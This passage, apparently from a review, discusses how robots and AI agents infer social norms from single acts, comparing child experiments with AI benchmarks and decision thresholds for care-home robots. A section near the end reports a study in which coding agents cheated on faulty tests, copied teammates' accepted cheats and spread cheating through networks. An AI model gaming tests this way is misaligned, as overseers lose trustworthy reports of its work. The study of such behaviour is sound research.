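General lists of norms helped little. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five entries retrieved from a database of more than 150,000, compliance rose only to 24.5%. Rezaei and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2% by giving it the five most relevant examples from their own benchmark, but random examples raised it only to 41.3%. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but worked examples from similar situations may be more useful than general rules. A care robot might then benefit more from a record of corrections by staff in its own home than from general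 etiquette rules.

### Familiar norms and local ones

A pretrained model helps more with norms that many people follow and write about, such as those for pill boxes, than with norms specific to one building. All of Rezaei and colleagues' annotators lived in the United States, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the norms in their benchmark are not culturally universal. So a high score on either benchmark would not show that a model can learn local norms.

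A strong general prior can make a robot misread a local norm. Western table settings usually put the glass on the right, so suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a norm that cups go on the right, 0.01 to a norm that they go on the left, and 0.09 to no norm. With the likelihoods from the earlier tray example, seeing a nurse put a cup on the left lowers the probability of the right-side norm only to 0.49 and raises that of the left-side norm to 0.15. The robot still favors the right-side norm, so it may treat the nurse's placement as a mistake and move the cup to the right. If a second nurse also chooses the left, the left-side norm becomes the most probable, at 0.55.

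The prior would then do little lasting harm, as long as the model revised its beliefs in roughly this way. Neither benchmark measures whether models revise their beliefs this way, because neither has a task where they must learn an unfamiliar norm from what someone does. Testing this would take arbitrary norms that the training data can't have covered.

### Four questions for each design

The designs differ in their starting assumptions, the cues they use, how widely they first apply a norm, and how they revise it.

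| Design | Default when nothing is known | Cues | Starting scope | Means of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership robot | The act is allowed | Stated rules, permissions and ownership claims | A stated rule as worded, less known exceptions; possibly every object after one unexplained prohibition | A counterexample narrows the rule if conflicts exceed 10% |
| Pepper | No answer is stored, and the robot can ask | Yes-or-no answers | Every place of the same kind | A conflicting answer changes the interval |
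| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Usually allowed | Better options that demonstrators pass up | Often everything the demonstrator did not do, unless the method penalizes broad constraints | In the strict version, one contrary demonstration rules a constraint out |
| Pretrained planner | Whatever its training suggests | The scene and the wording of the task | Society in general, as its training data reflect it | New instructions or examples in the prompt, or further training |

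Three-year-olds relied most on whether the adult acted on purpose and seemed familiar with the objects, and none of these systems uses either cue. The ownership robot and Pepper have no demonstrator, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that every demonstrator is competent. A vision-language model could perhaps recognize a slip or a puzzled look on video, but neither benchmark measures whether it would then be less likely to infer a norm.

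The ownership robot is probably the easiest for care-home staff to correct, because they can read its rules and state the right one. They can also correct a pretrained planner in plain language, but they will have to repeat the correction the next day unless it is stored with a record of which residents and rooms it applies to.

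## Whether current AI agents can tell a norm from a habit

A robot planner that uses the crosswalk may only be recalling a norm from its training data, so a fair test of whether AI agents can learn norms needs invented ones. Two studies from late 2026 use silly rules, norms that a group enforces even though they have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Both test normative competence, the ability to find out which norms a community enforces and act on them.

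### A hidden rule of style

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had language models debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two established members of the group, both GPT-5 Nano, followed a hidden rule about how to write their messages. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, was not told the rule. When its message followed the rule, the others shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. When its message broke the rule, they replied only "No response."

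Of the 48 rules, 38 concerned ordinary features of text, such as including a star, ending with "(end)" or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten used made-up words, such as opening with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" in place of "and". Each newcomer went through 50 questions, mostly watching the others at first and gradually taking part more.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the rules, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. It may have failed mainly because it didn't suspect that there was a rule to learn. Its instructions were to be informative and to find constructive ways of restarting the discussion if the others avoided it, with no mention of a norm. An agent that considers rules of style very unlikely has no reason to connect "No response." with a missing star, whereas three-year-olds seem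 to expect rules from the start.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a separate module, in which a second language model rewrites each message to fit the norm. They built four versions.

| Module | What the model sees | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Transcripts of past debates | Make the message consistent with how the others write |
| Infer + Edit | Transcripts in which the others follow the norm | State the norm, then edit the message to fit it |
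| Theory of Mind | Messages from the others and from the newcomer | Estimate what each member believes the norm is, combine the estimates, then edit |
| Contrastive | Messages that follow the norm, and newcomer messages that the others refused | Work out the difference, state the norm, then edit |

The modules helped, but unevenly. Newcomers followed the norm 69% of the time on average when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, and about 35% of the time with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit did best of the four modules, at 61%, although it never produces an explicit rule. Norms that required one small insertion were the easiest (61%) and exact counts were the hardest (17%). Getting a count right requires tracking the whole message, so some of these failures may come from carrying out the norm rather than discovering it. It is harder to explain why Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B opened with "gramblix"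 62% of the time when that was the norm, but opened with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was.

### Habits alongside the norm

In their central experiment, Wynn and colleagues also gave individual members of the group habits. For example, the group might require a lightning-bolt emoji, while members tended to add stars, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". The habits came from the same list as the norms, but nobody refused a message for leaving one out. A newcomer that understood the group would use the lightning bolt and ignore the rest.

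The newcomers copied the habits as well as the norm. The better a model followed the norm, the more habits it copied, and many models copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Wynn and colleagues chart these rates but don't give exact figures. Modules that attended to refusals still copied habits, though somewhat less.

The rules the modules wrote suggest that this was more than careless editing. In the lightning-bolt example, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain all four items, which combined the real norm with three false ones. It also gave some of the items a purpose, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points. In another case, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module wrote only that responses must include "velmish".

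The comparison between copying habits and following the norm is uneven, however, because Wynn and colleagues counted a message as over-imitation if it contained any of the habits. If a module picked up each pattern independently half the time, it would follow the one norm in 50% of messages but copy at least one of three habits in 88%. Some habits also appear by chance, since a message about an exam question may contain the word "side" anyway.

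Copying habits is also a more serious fault in some modules than in others. In the Direct Edit module, the model's instructions are to match the communication patterns in the transcripts, which include the members' habits. The Theory of Mind module receives the others' messages without the senders' names, so its input doesn't show that all the stars come from one member, though it does show that some messages have none. The Contrastive module is the fairest test, because its prompt includes the fact that breaking the norm leads to exclusion and an instruction to find the simplest rule that explains the difference.

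Even a newcomer with good instructions can fail to learn which symbol the norm requires. Once it puts both a lightning bolt and a star in every message, the others always answer, as they would whether the norm required the bolt or the star. To find out, it would have to leave out the star and see whether the others still answer. Copying everything carried no penalty in this experiment, so the newcomer had little reason to try this.

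### When copying is expensive

Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying habits a disadvantage. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models, both fell by more than half.

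Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying. This is plausible, but for this experiment they report how often newcomers answered correctly and followed the norm, not how often they wrote sonnets. A transcript full of sonnets might also make a single emoji harder to notice, so the module could miss the norm without copying anything. Counting the sonnets that newcomers wrote would show whether they were copying.

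They contrast the models with children, who copied less when copying had a downside in the 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues. But the downside there was damage to someone else's property, so the children had a moral reason to hold back. When copying hurt only the children themselves, as in the race against the orangutan puppet, they kept copying. A word limit is more like the race, because copying under it puts only the copier at a disadvantage.

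It is also unclear how well children separate norms from habits, because none of the experiments described so far presented an enforced norm and an unenforced habit side by side. The tea-party experiment came closest, but the speaker said outright which choices were personal. In the junk experiments, three-year-olds enforced an act that was at most one stranger's whim. Language models may well be worse than children at this, but nobody has given both the same test.

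### Fifty norms in a grid world

Li and colleagues, who built NormGym, made violations much easier to spot. Their newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a café or another public place, where five to nine other agents are heading for seats, counters and doors. Whenever an agent breaks the hidden norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears beside it for one step.

The 50 norms govern where agents may go, how and when they may move, how they line up, and who may use which doors, seats and areas. One norm forbids leaving by the bottom door, and another allows movement only on even-numbered turns. Others make the line zigzag away from the counter or assign each shirt color its own exit.

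The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it records its best guess and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then hold its last guess fixed and test the newcomer in new episodes, arranged so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. They count an episode as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without any violation.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the same layout | Joint success in a new layout |
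|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best performance on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Agents have more trouble finding the norm than following it. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success, which requires reaching the goal without breaking the norm. Opus 5 reached its goal 95.7% of the time but often broke the norm on the way.

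The human figure doesn't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5. About four people attempted each norm, and Li and colleagues reported the best performance because they only wanted to check that people can solve the problems. If each person had a 41% chance of succeeding, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time.

Joint success also doesn't reveal false norms, because an agent can obey many rules that don't exist and still get full marks if they don't keep it from its goals. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the rules in each model's final guess. Of the rules stated by Opus 5, the most successful newcomer, 43% were spurious and another 29% only repeated information from its instructions. In one case, it described the shape of the line correctly but also invented a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

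### Learning from what happens to others

The newcomers' guesses about the norm improved most after they were penalized for breaking it themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule against moving within six cells of anyone with a different shirt color. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a red cross, but the model revised the rule only after it received a penalty itself. By contrast, most people in the study said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

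Part of the models' difficulty may come from the memory that Li and colleagues gave them. The newcomer's notes record its own penalties, including up to five from before the last ten steps. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the current picture, and the notes keep it only if the newcomer mentioned it in its reasoning. But this can't fully explain why the model overlooked the 173 moves, because the notes did list the other agents' recent positions.

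The weak response to compliance is the most worrying result for robots that learn from a single demonstration. If a robot watches a nurse place one cup, the demonstration contains only compliance, with no violation or penalty, so a robot that learns mainly from penalties would learn almost nothing from it.

Training did little to change this. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. One version was trained to judge whether another agent's move would break the norm, as a child does before objecting to Max. Its accuracy at this task rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success stayed at zero. Adding training on choosing permitted moves raised joint success to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. The trained models' guesses still barely changed after they observed others. A larger model might benefit more from the same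 training.

### Why the two studies differ on habits

Li and colleagues also tested whether a habit would mislead a model. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the background agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbade a door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about lining up and giving way, so the habit did mislead it. Part of the decline could be chance, because there were so few episodes for each norm and the scores started out perfect and could only fall.

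This looks much better than the results in *Reading the Room*, which may be partly because GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the three models that Wynn and colleagues compared inside their modules. But among those three, the models that followed norms better also copied more habits. If greater ability does reduce copying, it must do so only in models more capable than those three.

A red cross is also easier to interpret than "No response." because it identifies one agent just after one move, which leaves few things it could be about. When a whole message is rejected with "No response.", the newcomer has to work out which of the message's many features was wrong or missing.

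The most important difference between the two studies is probably what they measured. Wynn and colleagues counted copied habits, while Li and colleagues checked whether the model reached its goals, obeyed the norm and named the right rule. An agent that copied everyone around it by pausing after every move could still have passed Li and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible, because a model may know which rule the group enforces and still copy the habit. Comparing them directly would require counting how often GPT-5.6 Sol paused.

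### Putting an AI agent in the child's place

Neither study tests learning from a single demonstration. The newcomers in *Reading the Room* go through 50 debates, and those in NormGym spend 200 steps watching a crowd that includes at least one agent who doesn't know the norm and can be penalized. The NormGym prompt and three of the four modules also tell the model that there is a norm to find, whereas a child who has seen one act has to decide whether there is one. In terms of the tray example, the NormGym agents start with a probability close to 1 that some norm exists.

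Robotics researchers test learning from one demonstration, but they usually don't score whether a robot can tell a norm from a habit. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) show a robot a video of a person doing a task, then give it a scene in which the objects may differ. If the person filled a cup from a teapot and the robot has only a water tap, it should use the tap. Without further training, each of the nine models they tested succeeded in fewer than 13% of attempts at new tasks. The hardest level rewards a robot for achieving the person's purpose by other means, as Max did when he lifted the board. But a child who thinks the person was showing how tea is served may consider the teapot essential.

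A more direct test would repeat the suction-cup experiment by Schmidt and colleagues and the later junk experiments in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* with an AI agent instead of a child. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Those experiments supply most of the conditions it would need, and the procedure would stay the same, except that the agent would watch on video or through a robot's cameras.

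| What the agent sees first | What its objections would show |
|---|---|
| An adult who seems to recognize the objects | Whether it infers a rule where children most often did (they protested in 62% of tasks) |
| The same act by an adult who seems to be inventing it | Whether signs of ignorance make it less sure (children protested in 28%) |
| The same act by an adult who seems neither confident nor puzzled | What it assumes by default, which the 2011 experiment could not show |
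| A stranger doing something pointless with junk | Whether it infers false norms |
| The same thing happening to the junk by accident | Whether it objects to anything it has not just seen |
| No demonstration | How often it objects to the third party anyway |

The demonstrator would address the agent in half of the runs with an adult or a stranger and ignore it in the other half. The objects and acts would have to be new, because a model may have been trained on descriptions of the 2011 experiment and answer as the children did. The third party should perform the demonstrated act in some runs and the alternative in others, to check that any objection depends on the demonstration.

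An agent's silence would be as hard to interpret as a shy child's. Developers train many models to be polite, which could keep an agent from correcting anyone, while an agent told to be helpful might comment on everything. A warm-up like the children's would show whether the agent is willing to speak up, though some runs should omit the warm-up in case it leads the agent to expect mistakes. After recording the agent's spontaneous reaction, researchers could ask how likely it thinks it is that a rule exists, and where and to whom the rule would apply. A language model, unlike a three-year-old, can answer with a probability, which researchers could compare with its behavior.

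Researchers could repeat the test hundreds of times with fresh copies of the agent, none of which would remember the other conditions. But 64 runs of one model all test the same learner, so they are not equivalent to testing 64 children. To draw conclusions about AI agents in general, researchers would need to test several models with many sets of objects.

The same setup could also test whether an AI agent infers a rule from watching alone, without taking a turn itself, and whether it extends the rule to other boards and rooms. The child experiments left both questions open.

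## What a robot gains and loses by inferring norms too readily

A robot that readily infers norms from single acts will sometimes follow rules that don't exist, but one that waits for more evidence will sometimes break real rules. How readily a robot should infer norms depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that a norm requires the nurse's placement of the cup, worked out from the prior and the act as in the earlier tray example. Let V be how much worse it is to break the norm than to follow it if the norm is real, and let C be the cost of complying when there is no norm. Ignoring the supposed norm then has an expected cost of pV, and complying has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The robot should comply when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

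p > C / (C + V)

A resident with a weak right arm may go thirsty if her cup is on the wrong side, but putting a cup on the left for no reason does almost no harm. If V is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the robot should comply even when it thinks there is probably no norm. In the earlier example, where rules governed one in ten ways of handling crockery, the probability of a left-side rule was 0.09 after the nurse's act, so the robot would have almost no reason to prefer complying or not complying.

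Following a norm that doesn't exist can also do more harm than breaking a real one. Suppose the robot once saw a nurse stop to disinfect a cart's wheels before entering a bedroom, and now someone in that room has fallen. If there is a norm because the resident is infectious, going straight in may do slightly more harm than the delay, so V, the difference, is 1. If the nurse stopped only because the cart had just rolled through a spill, disinfecting only delays urgent help, so C is 10. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 0.91. If the delay would do more harm than going straight in even when the norm is real, the robot should go in however sure it is of the norm.

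A single threshold for every norm works badly in such cases. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a reward that subtracts a penalty for each possible violation, weighted by the probability that the norm holds, which amounts to the rule above. To save computation, their agents use simpler methods, such as complying with any norm whose probability passes a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.95, the level at which their newcomer accepted a norm, makes sense only if needless compliance is 19 times as bad as a violation.

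The other method is to pick norms at random according to their probabilities, follow them for a while, and then pick again. An agent that does this sometimes skips a doubtful norm and can find out whether anyone objects, whereas one that always complies may never discover that a norm is false. But a robot that could ask a nurse about the cup norm should do that rather than test the norm by skipping it with a thirsty resident.

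Small burdens also add up. A robot that follows forty suspected norms for every tray will serve lunch late. The newcomers tested by Wynn and colleagues did worse at both the task and the norm when following the habits around them would have used up much of a 200-word limit.

### Correcting someone else

A robot needs a separate calculation to decide whether to correct another person, because the possible harms are different. Suppose a visiting daughter has put her mother's cup on the right. Staying silent about a real violation might do only 2 units of harm, since the daughter is sitting there and can pass the cup over. Wrongly telling her off might do 8. The robot should then speak only if it is more than 80% sure that she has broken a norm.

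| Decision | Cost of holding back if the norm is real | Cost of acting on it if there is no norm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on the left | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Disinfect the wheels before helping | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Tell the daughter to move the cup | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |

Before correcting her, the robot also has to be sure that the norm exists, that it covers visitors, and that it is the robot's place to bring it up. If the probability that the norm exists is 0.78, and each of the other conditions has an even chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is only about 0.2. The same evidence can therefore justify the robot in putting cups on the left itself and saying nothing when someone else doesn't.

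Metanorms, the norms about how to enforce other norms, vary substantially across societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. A robot that has correctly learned where cups go could therefore still be wrong about who may correct whom. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) asks whether machines should ever sanction people, and argues that this would at minimum require a well-designed governance structure to decide what they sanction. Otherwise a government could, for example, order every chatbot to rebuke impolite users.

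*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) gives an example of a correction that goes wrong. A company in western Europe builds a receptionist robot that politely asks visitors to remove clothing that covers their faces. The designers consulted people who shared that expectation, and nobody thought of Muslim women who cover their faces for religious reasons. In another example from the paper, a robot refuses commands containing swear words, which makes its users follow a rule they never chose.

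*Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) describes an experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams in which people viewed robots less favorably when the harshness of a response did not match the seriousness of the violation. The paper also cites evidence that robots that can talk are unusually persuasive, so people may go along with a mistaken correction.

A robot should sometimes speak up on weak evidence. If a nurse seems to be reaching for the wrong pill box, silence could be disastrous, and asking "Is that the right box?" takes only a few seconds. The robot should ask even if it strongly suspects that the nurse is right. It can also use the answer to revise its estimate of the norm.

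A robot has little reason to copy children's protests. Psychologists study protest because it is evidence of what a child has inferred, but engineers can inspect a robot's inferences directly if they design it to store them. Children's protests may not be deliberate attempts to enforce norms, if Heyes is right that children simply find the unexpected unpleasant.

### What a group gains from silly rules

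A robot that follows only the rules whose purpose it can see will miss many that people care about. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes the Awá of Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned to make arrows by working out their purpose might skip the smoke and choose any feathers, even though the Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

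Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also built a model in which such rules benefit a group. Its 100 agents meet in random pairs, one as the possible victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. A third party breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher, an agent that always penalizes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the third party obeys and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount at every meeting by signaling that they are punishers. Agents estimate how many punishers there are from the bystanders they meet, and they can leave the group for good.

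Silly rules add interactions in which agents risk nothing beyond the effort of signaling. Agents can use these interactions to learn how reliably the group enforces its rules, which helps them decide whether to stay.

Whether silly rules helped the simulated groups depended on what the agents already knew. When 60% of agents were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, more silly rules made groups shrink and collapse more often, because the agents gave up some of their payoffs for information they didn't need. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the agents less sure, silly rules helped as long as signaling reduced payoffs only slightly. About 75% of groups in which nine out of ten meetings involved a silly rule survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. When only 40% of agents were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their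 members because they were losing out by staying.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found another possible benefit, practice at enforcement. Their agents collected berries of 24 colors, worth 4 points each. One color was poisonous and, after 100 time steps, cut the value of later berries to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, and agents in populations without rules never learned which color to avoid.

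In other populations, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different color, and any of them could zap it with a beam. The attacker then earned 15 points and the zapped agent lost 35. An attacker that zapped an agent that had broken no taboo lost 20 points. In a third set of populations, one harmless berry was also taboo.

Agents with both taboos learned to punish sooner and spent less time poisoned than those with only the useful taboo. Over ten periods of training, the populations with the extra taboo earned more in total only in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and the result for the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice in enforcement. Chasing and zapping a violator is the same skill whatever the rule, so agents that learn it with the harmless berry can use it with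 the poisonous one, but they have to learn to avoid each berry separately.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the benefit tended to be larger with more agents, more colors of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect. The pattern was uneven, however, and the benefit peaked at eight agents.

Silly rules therefore helped when they added little enough burden and agents either were unsure whether others would enforce the rules or had not yet learned to enforce them. A care home whose staff already enforce the rules about medicine would probably gain less from another rule about cups.

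A bigger problem with using these results to defend a robot that infers norms freely is that the agents in both studies cannot infer a false norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agents know all the rules from the start, and Köster and colleagues' agents can see who has broken one. Both studies support respecting arbitrary rules that a group really enforces, but when a robot obeys an imaginary cup rule, nobody learns whether the staff enforce the real ones.

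The berry game also shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose an agent had to guess which berries were taboo and whether another agent had eaten one. Skipping a berry costs at most 4 points, while eating a taboo berry costs 35 if someone always punishes it. If we ignore the poison, the agent should skip any color with more than an 11% chance of being taboo. But it should zap another agent only if it is more than 57% sure that the other agent broke a taboo, because it gains 15 points if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong.

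A robot should also keep track of whether a rule seems silly or important, since V depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that treats all enforced rules as equally important will neglect them all equally when it can't follow every one. When half the staff are ill, the robot should give up the cup rule before the medicine rule.

### When the demonstration is a violation

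Learning a norm from one act is safe only if the demonstrator is doing the right thing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what AI agents do when a teammate breaks a rule. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

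When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect, because some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and agents on a team with an easy one would both see more cheating and cheat more. A later experiment avoided this by controlling what agents saw. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one model, from 9% to 86% in a second and from 17% to 58% in a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

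The agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, or they may have only learned from it how to pass the test. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But 68% is still high, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case, which suggests that they also learned the method.

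These agents had an explicit rule, and one example was often enough to override it. This is a warning for robots that learn from single acts, even though the agents, unlike a child making an inference about the suction cup, did not have to conclude that the act was required. In the care home, a nurse might lift a resident alone although the rules call for two people, and a supervisor might walk past without comment. The robot should check what it sees against its existing rules before learning from it.

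Coggins and Steinert consider it safer to assume that an apparent violation is real than to take it as a sign that the norm is changing. But a robot that always assumed a violation would be slow to notice when people had dropped a norm, as when many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Early correction seems to work much better than late correction. In Vaid's experiment, 20% of agents still cheated after an honest agent warned the team about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been labeled "accepted". Staff would therefore do well to tell a robot about the two-person rule before it watches anyone lift a resident.

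### One mistake in many robots

If one child wrongly believes in a suction-cup rule, her playmates may disagree with her. But a company could install the same model of robot in hundreds of care homes, and if the robots share what they learn, one nurse's whim could become a rule in all of them.

Mistakes can also spread between robots that only watch each other. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Without warnings from honest agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though no submission carried a label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

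How agents pass on what they have seen also affects how often they cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Copies of a robot can mislead one another even if they share no memory. In the tray example, a second nurse who puts a cup on the left adds evidence of a norm, but a robot that does so because it copied the first nurse adds none. Another robot that counts the copied action as evidence becomes more confident in the norm, keeps putting cups on the left, and so gives the next robot another misleading example.

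People can be misled in the same way. Coggins and Steinert discuss pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group follow a norm because each thinks the others support it, even though many privately dislike it. For example, students at one college joined in binge drinking because they believed their friends approved of it. A robot that follows an unpopular norm can make it look more popular than it is.

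A robot should therefore record who performed each act it learns from, and give no weight to acts by copies of itself. Robots in different homes should share a norm only after staff have confirmed both the norm and the places and people it applies to.

### Where the comparison with children breaks down

Expecting norms everywhere may serve a three-year-old well, but a robot's circumstances are different. Most of the differences affect the consequences of a mistake rather than how likely an act is to reflect a norm. If a robot has separate thresholds for acting on a norm, these differences should change the thresholds, not the prior. They justify a weaker or stronger prior only in a learner that acts on whichever interpretation it rates most probable.

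Children have years of correction by parents, teachers and playmates ahead of them. Staff in a care home have less time to teach a robot, and they may never notice that it puts cups on the left for no reason. This favors giving the robot a weaker prior that a single act reflects a norm. The robot should also store its confidence in each norm and the evidence for it, so that a single correction can overturn a norm it learned from a single act. Unlike a child's false norm, a robot's can be deleted outright if the software lets staff see it.

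Children also have little power. An adult can ignore a three-year-old who says that a cup is in the wrong place, but a resident may find it hard to ignore a robot that controls her tray. The robot's power favors a weaker prior for enforcing norms, but it can favor a stronger one for complying with them, since a robot strong enough to lift a person could do serious harm by missing a safety norm. The best reason to give the robot separate thresholds for complying and enforcing is that no single prior suits both.

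A child is usually a member of the group she is watching, so its norms are likely to apply to her. They may not apply to a robot, since some rules, such as those about breaks and uniforms, are for human staff, and others may apply only to machines. This is a reason for the robot to start with a weaker prior than a child's that a nurse's act binds it, and a still weaker one that it may hold others to the same norm. On the other hand, if large numbers of machines ignored a group's silly rules, people might find it harder to tell whether the group still enforces its norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility, but their model doesn't show whether it is true.

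Uncertainty about whom a norm covers is also a reason to start with a narrow scope. Otherwise a robot can overgeneralize, like the ownership robot, which could turn one forbidden mug into a ban on picking up anything. How narrow the scope should be depends on what the robot does with the norm. In the earlier example with several possible scopes, after one nurse's act, the probability that a norm covered the next tray was 0.63 in the same dining room and 0.16 elsewhere in the home. Both are above the cup's compliance threshold of 0.09, so the robot can put cups on the left in both places, unless the other dining room has a different custom or the cup's position matters less there. Neither probability is high enough to justify correcting a visitor. A narrow scope therefore matters most for norms that the robot would enforce or that are burdensome to follow.

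Finally, a child may live in her community for decades, so she has time to benefit from early practice at following and enforcing its norms. A robot may move to another home next year, and engineers can give it new skills without years of practice. This removes one reason to give it a strong prior that the actions it sees reflect norms, especially norms it would enforce. But a robot can also remember a norm after the people it learned from are gone. If it records when it last saw evidence for each norm and lowers its confidence over time, it will be less likely to enforce a seating rule that residents gave up years ago.
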